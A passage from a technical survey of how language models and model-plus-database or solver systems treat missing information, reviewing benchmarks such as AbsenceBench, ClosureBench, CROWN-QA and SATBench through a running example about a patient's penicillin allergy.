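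The remaining difference is the best evidence that the signal reflects more than familiarity, especially since a trained probe separated obscure names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.82–0.91. Brzezinka suggests that the invented names may look slightly unnatural or that the models may have partial familiarity with the real ones. Neither explanation requires the models to represent whether a person exists, but the experiment can't rule out that they do. Whatever the signal meant, it rarely led the models to express doubt. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined twice and hedged once.

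Models can distinguish real from fictional when asked. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measures the probability that a model assigns to "real" for real people, fictional characters such as Elizabeth Bennet, and made-up names that don't appear on the web. A model that classifies Bennet as fictional must use something other than familiarity, since she is at least as well known as most real people. Its training text probably describes her as a character in a novel, but contains no such description for a made-up name.

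This may make its judgements about made-up names less stable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares the average probability that models assign to "real" for real and invented entities. Training models to believe single false facts reduced the gap between the two averages from 0.938 to 0.620. The average for real entities stayed around 0.95, so the average for invented ones must have risen to about a third. Researchers would need to add real but obscure names, and see whether the models called them fictional, to find out whether the models had been judging existence or just familiarity.

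Benchmarks can build in the same confusion. *PhantomBench* (2026) creates "non-existent" concepts by combining parts of existing ones and removing any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. This applies the closed-world assumption to the collection. The assumption works well enough for invented technical terms, but a village clinic that nobody has written about online would also count as nonexistent.

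An "unknown name" signal for Mary would mean only that the model has learned little or nothing about her. The signal would be the same whether or not she was allergic to penicillin, so it could justify "I don't know" but not "no". Unfamiliarity is better evidence of nonexistence where the training text covers every case, as with presidents of the United States. If a model doesn't recognise "President Wilson Brown", that is good evidence that there was no such president up to the date when its training text ends.

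## Tests of whether language models read missing information correctly

If a pharmacist has recorded that a list contains all of Mary's drug allergies, and penicillin isn't on it, a reader can tell from the list and that statement alone that she isn't allergic to penicillin. A language model can receive both in its prompt, so it needs no prior information about Mary. It has to detect that penicillin is missing from the list and determine whether the list covers drugs. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and many models have trouble with both.

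### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. A simple program can solve this task by comparing the two texts line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

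Models detected added text much better than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code changes. The same models averaged 57 points lower on omissions.

The researchers suspect that attention explains the difference. An attention head can only draw on tokens that are present, and a deleted line leaves none. To test this, they marked each gap with "missing line". Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader.

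All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they still lead the ranking on the project's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists a higher score from May 2026, for a pipeline in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code. The pipeline scored 98.6% on the poems and 100% on the number sequences, but only 45% on the code changes. If that score holds up, even an older model can write a program for the easier comparisons that other models often get wrong when they read the text themselves.

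A hospital usually has no complete original to compare a record with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors, and points out that nobody can mark the gaps in such a note without already knowing what is missing. A panel that reviewed the suspected errors confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions. An automated search for a better prompt produced one that has the model go through a list of items, which turns the search for gaps into a series of checks on what is present. For Mary's notes, such a prompt might have the model report what the notes contain about drug allergies, then food allergies, and so on.

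### Following a stated rule

A model that notices information is missing still has to interpret its absence. Tests such as AbstentionBench reward a model for declining to answer, so they can't detect one that declines even though a complete source supports "no". *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models follow explicit instructions on how to interpret missing facts. Each of its 320 scenarios has three versions with the same facts, rules and question, but one prescribes the open-world assumption, one the closed-world assumption and one local closure.

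In one scenario, the prompt contains a single fact, that Service F passed its unit tests. A rule states that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The model has to judge whether Service F may deploy. A program determines the right answer as follows:

1. It applies the rules to the facts until nothing new appears. If the claim is among the results, the answer is "true". The prompt doesn't mention approval for Service F, so the rule yields nothing.
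2. If the prompt explicitly negates the claim, the answer is "false". This prompt contains no negative facts.
3. Otherwise the claim is missing, and the assumption settles the answer. For Service F, it is "unknown" in the open-world version and "false" in the closed-world version. It is also "false" under local closure, because the prompt lists the claim's predicate (the property or relation it uses), "may deploy", as complete.

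The answer depends on the predicate in the question, not on those in the rule's conditions. If only "has deployment approval" were complete, it would follow that Service F has no approval, but the answer would still be "unknown", because an unrecorded fact could permit the deployment. (Clark's completion would yield "no".)

In 192 scenarios the claim is missing, so the answer depends on the assumption. The other 128 are controls in which the claim is derivable or explicitly negated, and the answer is always the same. The controls make a poor model look good. A program that answered "unknown" for every missing claim would be right on all 384 control prompts and half of the other 576, an overall accuracy of 70%, but it would never get all three versions of a missing-claim scenario right. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore report that stricter measure too:

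| Model | Overall accuracy | All three versions right when the claim is missing | Local closure, complete predicate: right ("false") | Local closure, open predicate: right ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
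| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never treated an open predicate as complete, but they often answered "unknown" for a complete one. They did this even though the prompt explains that a missing fact with a complete predicate is false and that this "does not require an explicit negative fact". Mistral Small and Llama Scout made many errors of both kinds.

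Llama 4 Maverick nearly solves the benchmark, so confusing questions or wrong labels are unlikely to explain the other models' errors. Its top score is surprising because Meta released it in 2025, before the DeepSeek and Mistral models came out, it scored only 40% on AbsenceBench, and its sister model Scout came last here. General ability alone therefore doesn't explain how well a model follows these rules.

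Some of the better scores also drop when the temperature setting changes. The main results come from runs at temperature 0, where a model picks the most likely token at each step. When the models instead sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the stricter measure fell from 77.4% to 61.1%.

In one extension, the researchers tested whether the errors carry over into decisions by having the model approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the assumption made the claim false, the model should have denied the request, but the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information 21–23% of the time, and Llama Scout did so 46% of the time. A model that made this mistake with Mary's list would have the doctor repeat an interview that the pharmacist had already done.

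Another extension provides two sources, one complete for certain predicates and one partial. The model must answer, name the source it relied on and state how it treated the missing fact. Mistral Medium answered correctly 91.6% of the time but got all three parts right only 79.3% of the time. For most models, the more common error was again failing to treat a fact missing from the complete source as false, rather than treating a fact missing from the partial source as false. DeepSeek Flash showed the opposite pattern, making the first error in only 4.7% of cases and the second in 29.7%.

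The last extension is a conversation in three turns. At first no predicate is complete, then all are, and finally only some. In half of the 100 conversations, the final list of complete predicates still includes the one in question, so the answer should stay "false". Llama Maverick always kept it, but DeepSeek Pro went back to "unknown" in 4% of these conversations, DeepSeek Flash in 18%, Mistral Medium in 33%, Mistral Small in 79% and Llama Scout in 97%. The models hardly ever failed when the answer should change. Some apparently respond to any shortening of the list as if nothing were complete any more. If the pharmacist withdrew a completeness statement about Mary's food allergies, such a model might stop answering "no" about penicillin.

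ClosureBench builds all its prompts from templates, so it measures how well models follow a formal instruction, not how they read an ordinary document.

### Judging what a source covers

Ordinary documents rarely list the predicates they cover completely. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark in which a model has to work out from the text how much the source covers. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of short texts. The two texts in a pair have the same question and the same facts, and neither mentions the item in question. The right answer is "no" for the text that covers everything the question asks about and "unknown" for the one that doesn't.

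For example, a question asks whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both texts list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. One text attributes the titles to the conference's "master index", and the other to its "highlights digest".

In half of the pairs, the source that doesn't support "no" is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but has the wrong scope, such as a full list of main-track papers when the question is about all tracks. Some texts state their coverage outright ("this is the complete list"), some paraphrase it, and some imply it only through the type of source. Others mention a complete source without establishing that the facts shown are all it contains.

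Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models with seven prompts. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule stated | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
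| Rule and "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule and a second check | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Coverage report | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Coverage report and step-by-step reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Without a rule, all three models over-closed (wrongly answered "no") more than they under-closed (wrongly withheld a "no"). A rule to answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question made every model more accurate overall. Step-by-step reasoning helped further, though not with every kind of text. It made Qwen's "no" answers from complete sources more reliable, but also led to more wrong "no" answers when a complete source had the wrong scope.

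The other additions mostly reduced one error but increased the other. An instruction to answer "unknown" if uncertain halved Qwen's over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Asking the models to check their first answer made Qwen answer "unknown" more often and Gemma answer "no" more often.

The models did worst when the type of source only implied that coverage was partial. With four of the prompts (no rule, the rule, the rule with reasoning, and the coverage report), they answered correctly for 82–100% of the implicitly complete sources but only 0–28% of the implicitly partial ones. They usually treated a highlights digest like a master index. Qwen with a second check had the highest accuracy of any prompt on the partial sources, at 57.7%, but it then got only 53.8% of the complete sources right. It got both texts of a pair right 14.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected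 from tossing a coin for each text.

But when the text stated the coverage outright, the same models got both texts right in 95–100% of the pairs with a partial source, if they had the rule and reasoned step by step. So they could apply the rule but often failed to infer the coverage it depends on.

The implied cases may be unclear. The right answers come from the settings of the program that generated the texts, and the researchers inspected only a sample by hand. "The master index lists these paper titles" supports "no" only if the reader takes it to mean that the index lists no others. A cautious reader might answer "unknown" for both the index and the highlights digest. The models mostly answered "no" for both, which is harder to defend because a highlights digest leaves things out by design. Having people answer the same questions would show how clear the hints are.

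The coverage reports help to locate the error. The model describes the scope of the question, then describes what the source covers and whether that coverage is complete, and finally decides whether the source covers the question. Such a report isn't a certificate, because a program can't verify the model's description of the source without some other way of knowing what the source covers. The researchers compared each wrong report with the answer key and noted the first part that was wrong:

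| First error in the report | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the question | 24.4% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Coverage of the source | 50.1% | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| Final decision | 25.5% | 30.7% | 1.3% |

The models went wrong most often when describing the source. However, counting only the first error makes the early parts look worse than the final decision, and a model's report may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

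A second part of CROWN-QA uses real documents, with 533 sets of questions about conference proceedings and drug labels. One question asks whether Section 5 of the label for the drug atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, only subsection 5.2, or the label's highlights, which warn that they omit information. None of the three contains the phrase, so the right answer is "no" for the whole section and "unknown" for the others. For the proceedings, the model sees all the titles from two collections, all the titles from one of them, or a selection from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the right answer this often:

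| Documents and model | Everything in scope ("no") | Complete for one part ("unknown") | Selection or highlights ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings, Qwen | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Proceedings, Haiku | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Proceedings, Gemma | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |
| Drug labels, Qwen | 94.8% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Drug labels, Haiku | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Drug labels, Gemma | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |

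The results were similar to those for the artificial texts. The models' answers were usually consistent with the warning in the highlights, but the models often answered as if a selection of titles were the whole list. Without step-by-step reasoning and given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, while Gemma answered "no" to nearly all of them.

### Why the errors go in different directions

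Most models tested in ClosureBench err towards "unknown" when told how to treat missing facts, but those in CROWN-QA often err towards "no" when they have to infer what a source covers. A model that errs towards "no" might read a discharge summary that doesn't mention penicillin and report that Mary isn't allergic to it. This error may be more common in practice, since few documents state what they leave out.

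One possible explanation is that models follow the conventions of the text they are given. In a logic exercise with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", the answer for an unstated fact is often "unknown". In everyday writing, a list given in answer to a question is usually meant to be complete, much as Kaplan's users took "Nil" to be an informative reply. Training text would teach both habits. A model would then have to override the first when it reads ClosureBench's list of complete predicates, and the second when it reads the words "highlights digest".

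The models may instead make little use of coverage information and fall back on a default that depends on the prompt. This would explain why DeepSeek Flash switched from under-closure to over-closure when the facts came from two sources, and why Qwen and Gemma gave opposite answers about the proceedings. It can't be the whole explanation, because the CROWN-QA models did so well when the text stated the coverage and they reasoned step by step.

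The difference may also come from the choice of models, since the two benchmarks have none in common. Models may also react differently to the labels, because ClosureBench calls a negative answer "false" and CROWN-QA calls it "certified negative".

Running the same models on both benchmarks would show how much the results depend on the model. Researchers could also swap the features that differ between the benchmarks, replacing ClosureBench's list of complete predicates with a phrase like "the master register of approvals" and adding a formal list of complete relations to CROWN-QA's texts. If the errors changed direction with the wording, that would support the explanation based on conventions. For models with public weights, researchers could copy the activations for "master index" into the model's run on the text about the highlights digest. If the answer then changed from "unknown" to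 "no", the model would be using what it represents about the source.

Neither benchmark includes the strongest commercial models, and no one seems to have published results for them on either one. The closest evidence comes from a related task. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 53 puzzles from a linguistics competition for school students. Each puzzle has example sentences in a foreign language with English translations, followed by new sentences to translate. The researchers made two altered copies of each puzzle, one without a random example and the other without the most important example. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, they removed the only example that contains *hoti*, the word for "is".

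The prompt told the models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if the examples were not enough. Across the 106 altered copies, GPT-5.4 never abstained on a puzzle it had attempted in its original form, Gemini did so twice, and Claude did so 21 times. However, Claude abstained about as often after a random deletion as after a targeted one. Gemini often did as well as before, perhaps because it remembered the puzzle or worked out the missing word from related forms, so a failure to abstain doesn't show that a model invented its answer. But an answer from memory still breaks the instruction to use only the examples. A doctor who asks what Mary's record shows needs to know when a model has filled a gap in it from another source.

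### Puzzles without a solution

The doctor may also ask for a drug that meets several conditions when no such drug exists. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, tested this kind of case by turning logical formulas into 2,100 puzzles and asking whether all the conditions in each puzzle can hold together. One is about three musicians:

- Carol plays rock.
- If Carol plays rock, Bob plays jazz.
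- If Bob plays jazz, Alice plays jazz.
- Alice does not play jazz.

The first three conditions imply that Alice plays jazz, which the fourth rules out, so the puzzle has no solution. Only three yes/no choices matter here, giving eight combinations. The average puzzle has about 36 such choices, giving tens of billions of combinations. One working combination shows that a puzzle is solvable, but showing that it is unsolvable takes an argument that rules out every combination.

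On the hardest puzzles, which have 31 to 50 conditions, the 22 tested models were right about 67.3% of the solvable ones on average but only 39.3% of the unsolvable ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the models leaned towards "solvable":

| Model | Hard, solvable: right | Hard, unsolvable: right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% |
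| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% |

Llama 4 Maverick, which nearly solved ClosureBench, called most of the unsolvable puzzles solvable. DeepSeek-R1 leaned the other way, so the bias isn't universal.

Wei and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind the correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified 83.0% of the solvable puzzles but gave a valid solution for only 46.1%. It correctly identified 66.4% of the unsolvable puzzles and gave a valid reason for 61.1%. Its correct "unsolvable" verdicts therefore usually had an argument behind them, but its "solvable" verdicts were often little more than guesses. GPT-4o, which did the checking, agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time. It counted any choice that the model didn't mention as "no", so it could have marked some incomplete but correct solutions as wrong.

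Later studies found the same bias in other tests. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3% of the unsolvable problems solvable. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports a rate of 80.0% for Llama3-70B, which rose when the prompt's framing put pressure on the model. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o1 detected more unsolvable formulas than general-purpose models did, though their accuracy also fell as the formulas grew.

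The bias may again come from convention, since most published puzzles have a solution. It resembles the behaviour of the models that kept choosing an option after Kim and Jung removed the right one. If the model has to name a drug, the doctor can catch a false "solvable" fairly easily, because a pharmacist can check that drug against each condition. A claim that no drug in stock meets the conditions is harder to check, unless the model also identifies the conflicting conditions or a solver supplies a machine-checked proof.

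## Systems that join a language model to a database or a logic solver

A language model that misreads lists and puzzles can leave the lookup to a database and the search to a solver. The model then only has to translate the doctor's question into a formal language, and a program with fixed rules computes the answer without guessing, though the translation may still contain a guess. For each design, a hospital would want to know which of the five kinds of missing answer it can give, what determines which one it gives, which errors would go unnoticed, and what it costs.

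### One empty result, many causes

Developers call the translation of everyday questions into database queries text-to-SQL. For "Is Mary allergic to penicillin?" a model might write:

```
SELECT substance FROM allergies
WHERE patient = 'Mary' AND substance = 'penicillin'
```

Mary's only row is latex, so the query returns nothing, and the obvious way to put that into words is "no". But the same empty result can come about in many ways:

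| What happened | What the query looked for | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|
| Mary is not allergic | substance = 'penicillin' | none |
| Nobody asked her about drugs | substance = 'penicillin' | none |
| The doctor misspelt the drug | substance = 'penicilin' | none |
| A clerk stored the allergy as "Penicillin G" | substance = 'penicillin' | none |
| The model chose the wrong column | reaction = 'penicillin' | none |
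| There is no allergy table, so the model searched the diagnoses | diagnosis = 'penicillin' | none |

A misspelling, a different stored name or a wrong column would make the result empty even if Mary's record listed a severe penicillin allergy. A missing table should be easier to notice, because a query that names it produces an error message. But models often avoid the error by substituting data that the database does have. In an example from *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), a user asks for a patient's address, which the hospital database doesn't store. The model's query selects the patient's admission location and relabels it "address". *SCARE* also gives a missed penicillin allergy as an example of what a wrong query could cause.

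Mismatched names are common. *AmbiSQL* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks about "New York City" when the database stores "NYC". *LLMSQL* (2025) traces some of the empty results in WikiSQL, an older collection of test questions, to differences in capitalization.

### Treating "nothing" as a mistake

Many systems respond to an empty result by trying again. When a query returns no rows or a count of zero, the system in *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to check how the database formats its values, try looser matching and check how it joined the tables. This helps if the model searched for charter number "40" and the database stores "0040". According to Wang and colleagues, two other systems repeat the process until they get a non-empty result or reach a retry limit. *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (Alekseev, Chaichuk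 and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter program for Wikidata, which discards any query that returns an empty set and tells the user that it cannot generate an accurate one.

These rules all leave little room for the possibility that "none" is the correct answer. If Mary has no penicillin allergy, the first query was right, and each retry could replace it with a wrong one. Looser matching might find "tolerated penicillin in 2019" in a comments column and turn a correct "no" into a false "yes". Lee and colleagues observed a similar error with the question "Albumin?", which is too vague to answer. The proposed query returned nothing, and instead of asking what the user meant, a model rewrote the query to return the word "albumin".

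The usual tests don't penalise this habit. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced BIRD, a standard set of text-to-SQL questions. When a question's query returned NULL, the experts who checked the set changed the question's conditions until the query returned something. MCI-SQL, which writes nine candidate queries for each question and allows up to six rounds of interaction, gets 76.4% of BIRD's test questions right. In one comparison, correcting queries as it writes them raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 71.1%. That gain doesn't measure how often the corrections would spoil a right answer of "none".

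### Questions the database cannot express

Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability*, distinguish two failures that can both look like an empty result. In their example, a user asks which book Quentin Blake illustrated. If the knowledge base has no "illustrator" relation, no query can express the question, so the system should return "no knowledge". If the relation exists but has no entry for Blake, the system should return the query together with "no answer".

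The program treats an empty result as only a possible error. It translates each query back into English and checks whether the meaning has changed. A query for books that Blake wrote fails this check, even though it returns a book. When no query passes every check, the program looks for an answer that enough of the candidate queries return. If there is none, it gives one of the two labels.

Sawhney and colleagues count a question as answerable only if its result is non-empty, so a label of "no answer" still doesn't mean that the answer is "none". This suits their test data, where the gaps come from deleting parts of a knowledge base. But if a pharmacist had certified Mary's empty list of drug allergies as complete, the same label would be under-closure, because the correct answer would be "none".

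A system can also return the right label for the wrong reason. A simpler system that Sawhney and colleagues tested scored 80.4 for its answers to unanswerable questions but only 37.2 for the queries behind them. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, had found the same weakness in three earlier systems. The reason matters to the doctor because it is worth looking for a missing entry but not a missing table.

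A fixed program can choose the reason for a refusal and leave only the wording to the model. In *PassiveQA* (2026), code checks whether the question is too vague, whether the knowledge base covers the topic but not the specific point, and whether it lacks the required information altogether. The model then writes a refusal based on the result. *GRASP* (2025) makes "no such query exists on this graph" a valid result of translating a question into a query.

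Models are less reliable when left to decide for themselves whether to answer. *KG-Guard* (2026) reports on a language model that answers from a retrieved part of a knowledge graph. When that part lacked the answer, the model declined 35–57% of the time, depending on the dataset, so it still answered about half of these questions. When the answer was there, it declined 1–11% of the time.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 1,800 flawed database questions and the 1,800 sound ones they came from. Some flawed questions were ambiguous or self-contradictory, and others needed data that the database didn't have. The results depended heavily on the prompt:

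| What the prompt said | Flaws detected | Sound questions that still got a query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flaws | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49.2% of the flaws. The strongest warning was false for the sound questions, but many models treated those questions as flawed, and Qwen3.5-397B wrote queries for only 0.4% of them. With the milder warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote queries for 99.5% of the sound questions.

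With the milder warning, the models detected 97% of questions with contradictory conditions but only 59% of those that needed a missing table or column. As with the deleted lines in AbsenceBench, the models had more trouble detecting something absent than something wrong. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that in 73% of them the model had filled the gap with an unsupported assumption, such as that "person with id 5" meant the actor with that number.

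*EHRSQL* (2023) polled staff at a Korean university hospital for questions, and some were ambiguous or asked for information the database didn't store. Lee and colleagues tested whether a second check could catch such questions before the query runs. A separate classifier caught 93.0% of the unanswerable questions, but the full system preserved only 80.4% of the correct queries. When the model judged the question and the query in one step, it caught 70.7% of the unanswerable questions and preserved 97.9% of the correct queries. That combined step caught only 53.6% of newly written questions about columns that don't exist. No method corrected more than 53.8% of the wrong queries.

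A check that needs less computation uses the language model's activations. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read these activations as the model processes the question and the database's layout, before it writes any SQL. The average F1 score was about 88.5–88.8% on two models, and the check added roughly two milliseconds per question. The method needs access to the activations, and it puts ambiguous, out-of-scope and unsupported questions under one label. It might detect that a hospital has no allergy table, but it couldn't determine whether anybody had asked Mary about penicillin, because it doesn't use the stored data.

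*Query Carefully* (2025) uses a prompt with explicit rules for when to give no answer and examples of unanswerable questions about a biomedical database. Adding those examples didn't make the answers to ordinary questions worse.

### Translating text into logic

A logic solver can look up facts and also combine them with rules. Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, all from 2023, established an approach in which a language model translates a text and a question into formulas, and a solver works out what follows. Logic-LM picks a solver to suit the problem and sends error messages back to the model so it can correct its formulas. LINC makes several translations and takes a majority vote on the solver's answers. SatLM writes the problem as constraints, and its solver can detect when they contradict each other or allow more than one answer. Other developers had models write facts for answer set programs.

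With a prover for first-order logic, two searches decide the answer. If the prover can derive the claim, the answer is "true", and if it can derive the claim's negation, the answer is "false". If both searches finish without a proof, the answer is "unknown". Suppose Mary's notes record that a test ruled out a penicillin allergy, and that anyone allergic to amoxicillin is also allergic to penicillin. The doctor asks about amoxicillin, and the model writes:

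- ¬allergic(Mary, penicillin)
- allergic(p, amoxicillin) → allergic(p, penicillin)

The prover derives that Mary isn't allergic to amoxicillin. But if the model leaves out the rule, or writes "penicillin" in one formula and "penicillins" in the other, the prover can't prove the statement true or false, and the answer becomes "unknown". Nothing in the output distinguishes this error from a real gap in the notes. This is consistent with what LINC's developers reported. Compared with a model reasoning in words, LINC was more often right when it answered "true" or "false", but it missed more of the cases where one of those was the correct answer.

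The damage depends on the solver. With Prolog's negation as failure, a lost fact leads to "no" instead of "unknown":

| Fact lost in translation | Answer about penicillin from a first-order prover | Answer from Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Mary is allergic to penicillin | unknown | no |
| A test ruled out the allergy | unknown | no |

Prolog's answer in the first row is dangerously wrong, and its answer in the second is right only by luck. A first-order prover, or an answer set program with explicit negation, is therefore a better choice for a hospital where a false "no" is a greater concern than an unnecessary test.

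Neither choice protects against the model mistranslating the text into a formula. If the model reverses a rule, the solver will derive the wrong conclusion without an error message. If the formulas contradict each other, a program that tries to prove the claim first will report "true" unless it has checked for consistency.

Solvers are most useful when a search has no solution, a case that language models often get wrong on their own. A solver can rule out every drug in stock, but its result covers only the drugs and conditions that the language model wrote down. Solving problems of this size usually takes little computation. Supplying the background knowledge takes more work, because clinical notes rarely mention that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, and a solver has no built-in knowledge of pharmacology. If the language model supplies such rules from memory, the answer again depends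 on the model's recall.

### Searching, and blocking weak answers

A search engine accepts ordinary words, so a model can use one without translating the question into a formal language. The search usually returns something, even when no document contains the answer. A search for Mary's penicillin allergy might return a leaflet about penicillin, a note about another patient and an article on allergies, and the model has to recognise that none of them answers the question.

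*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, with and without a search tool. Half the questions were unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The gain in accuracy is therefore much better established than the drop in abstention.

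The retrieved documents made a bigger difference. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 16–20% of the time when the documents contained only apparent support for an answer, and 89–99% of the time when they contained only signs that no answer existed. Such signs made up 13–22% of the retrieved material, since people mostly write down what they know. This shortage of recorded negatives, which knowledge bases also have, is hard to fix by adding text. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents containing such signs to the collection for each question, abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points.

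Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models that they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question was answerable raised abstention by 10–13 points and lowered accuracy by less than two. Search doubled the average token count per correct response, from 382 to 765. This count treats each search as 500 tokens and discounts the text the model reads.

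Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, put a gate between the model and the user. It measures three things on a scale from 0 to 1: how far three answers to the same question agree (A), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded (P), and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text (C). It then blocks the answer if

1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

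In a test with 50 questions and three older GPT models, the gate never blocked a question whose answer was in the text. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models had picked one source and kept to it, so their answers were consistent and shared words with the text. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a score of 0.54, just under the limit. If an allergist had ruled out a penicillin allergy for Mary but a clerk had recorded one, this gate could let either answer through.

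Hintsanen recommends combining the gate with an instruction to abstain. The combination was right on 96–98% of the questions, but the instruction alone did just as well for two of the three models, and for GPT-3.5-turbo the gate added only one correct answer out of 50. The gate looked stronger in a second test of 100 questions with no supplied text, where GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction only 62 times and the gate blocked every answer. This is partly due to the formula, because C is 0 without a text and an answer then passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35.

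The gate outputs only an abstention, so the doctor can't tell which kind of answer is missing. The gate may also withhold a correct "no". For example, if Mary's complete list contains only latex, the word "penicillin" in the reply has no match in the text, which lowers C.

### Networks trained through logic

In all these designs, the database or solver plays no part in training the model. Other systems build the logic into training. A network supplies uncertain facts, rules derive an answer from them, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors in the answer. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Logic Tensor Networks are well-known examples, and each treats "not" differently.

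Suppose a network reads a smudged word on Mary's allergy card and gives a probability of 0.7 to "penicillin" and 0.3 to "penicillamine", a different drug. DeepProbLog treats each reading as a possible world, applies the rules in each, and adds up the probabilities of the worlds where a claim holds. The probability of a penicillin allergy is 0.7, and the probability of "not allergic" is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These probabilities measure doubt about the handwriting. Within each world, the program treats any claim it can't derive as false, so if Mary has no card, no world contains an allergy and "not allergic" gets a probability of 1.

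NeurASP passes the network's probabilities to an answer set program. If one reading of the input leads to several stable models, they share its probability equally. Answer set programs allow explicit negation, so NeurASP can represent "unknown". Suppose the network gives probability 0.6 to "allergic to penicillin", 0.1 to "tolerates penicillin" and 0.3 to "no entry". One rule derives the allergy from the first reading, another derives its negation from the second, and no rule applies to the third. The result is "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with probability 0.1 and neither with probability 0.3. A DeepProbLog programmer could get the same effect by adding a separate relation for "not allergic".

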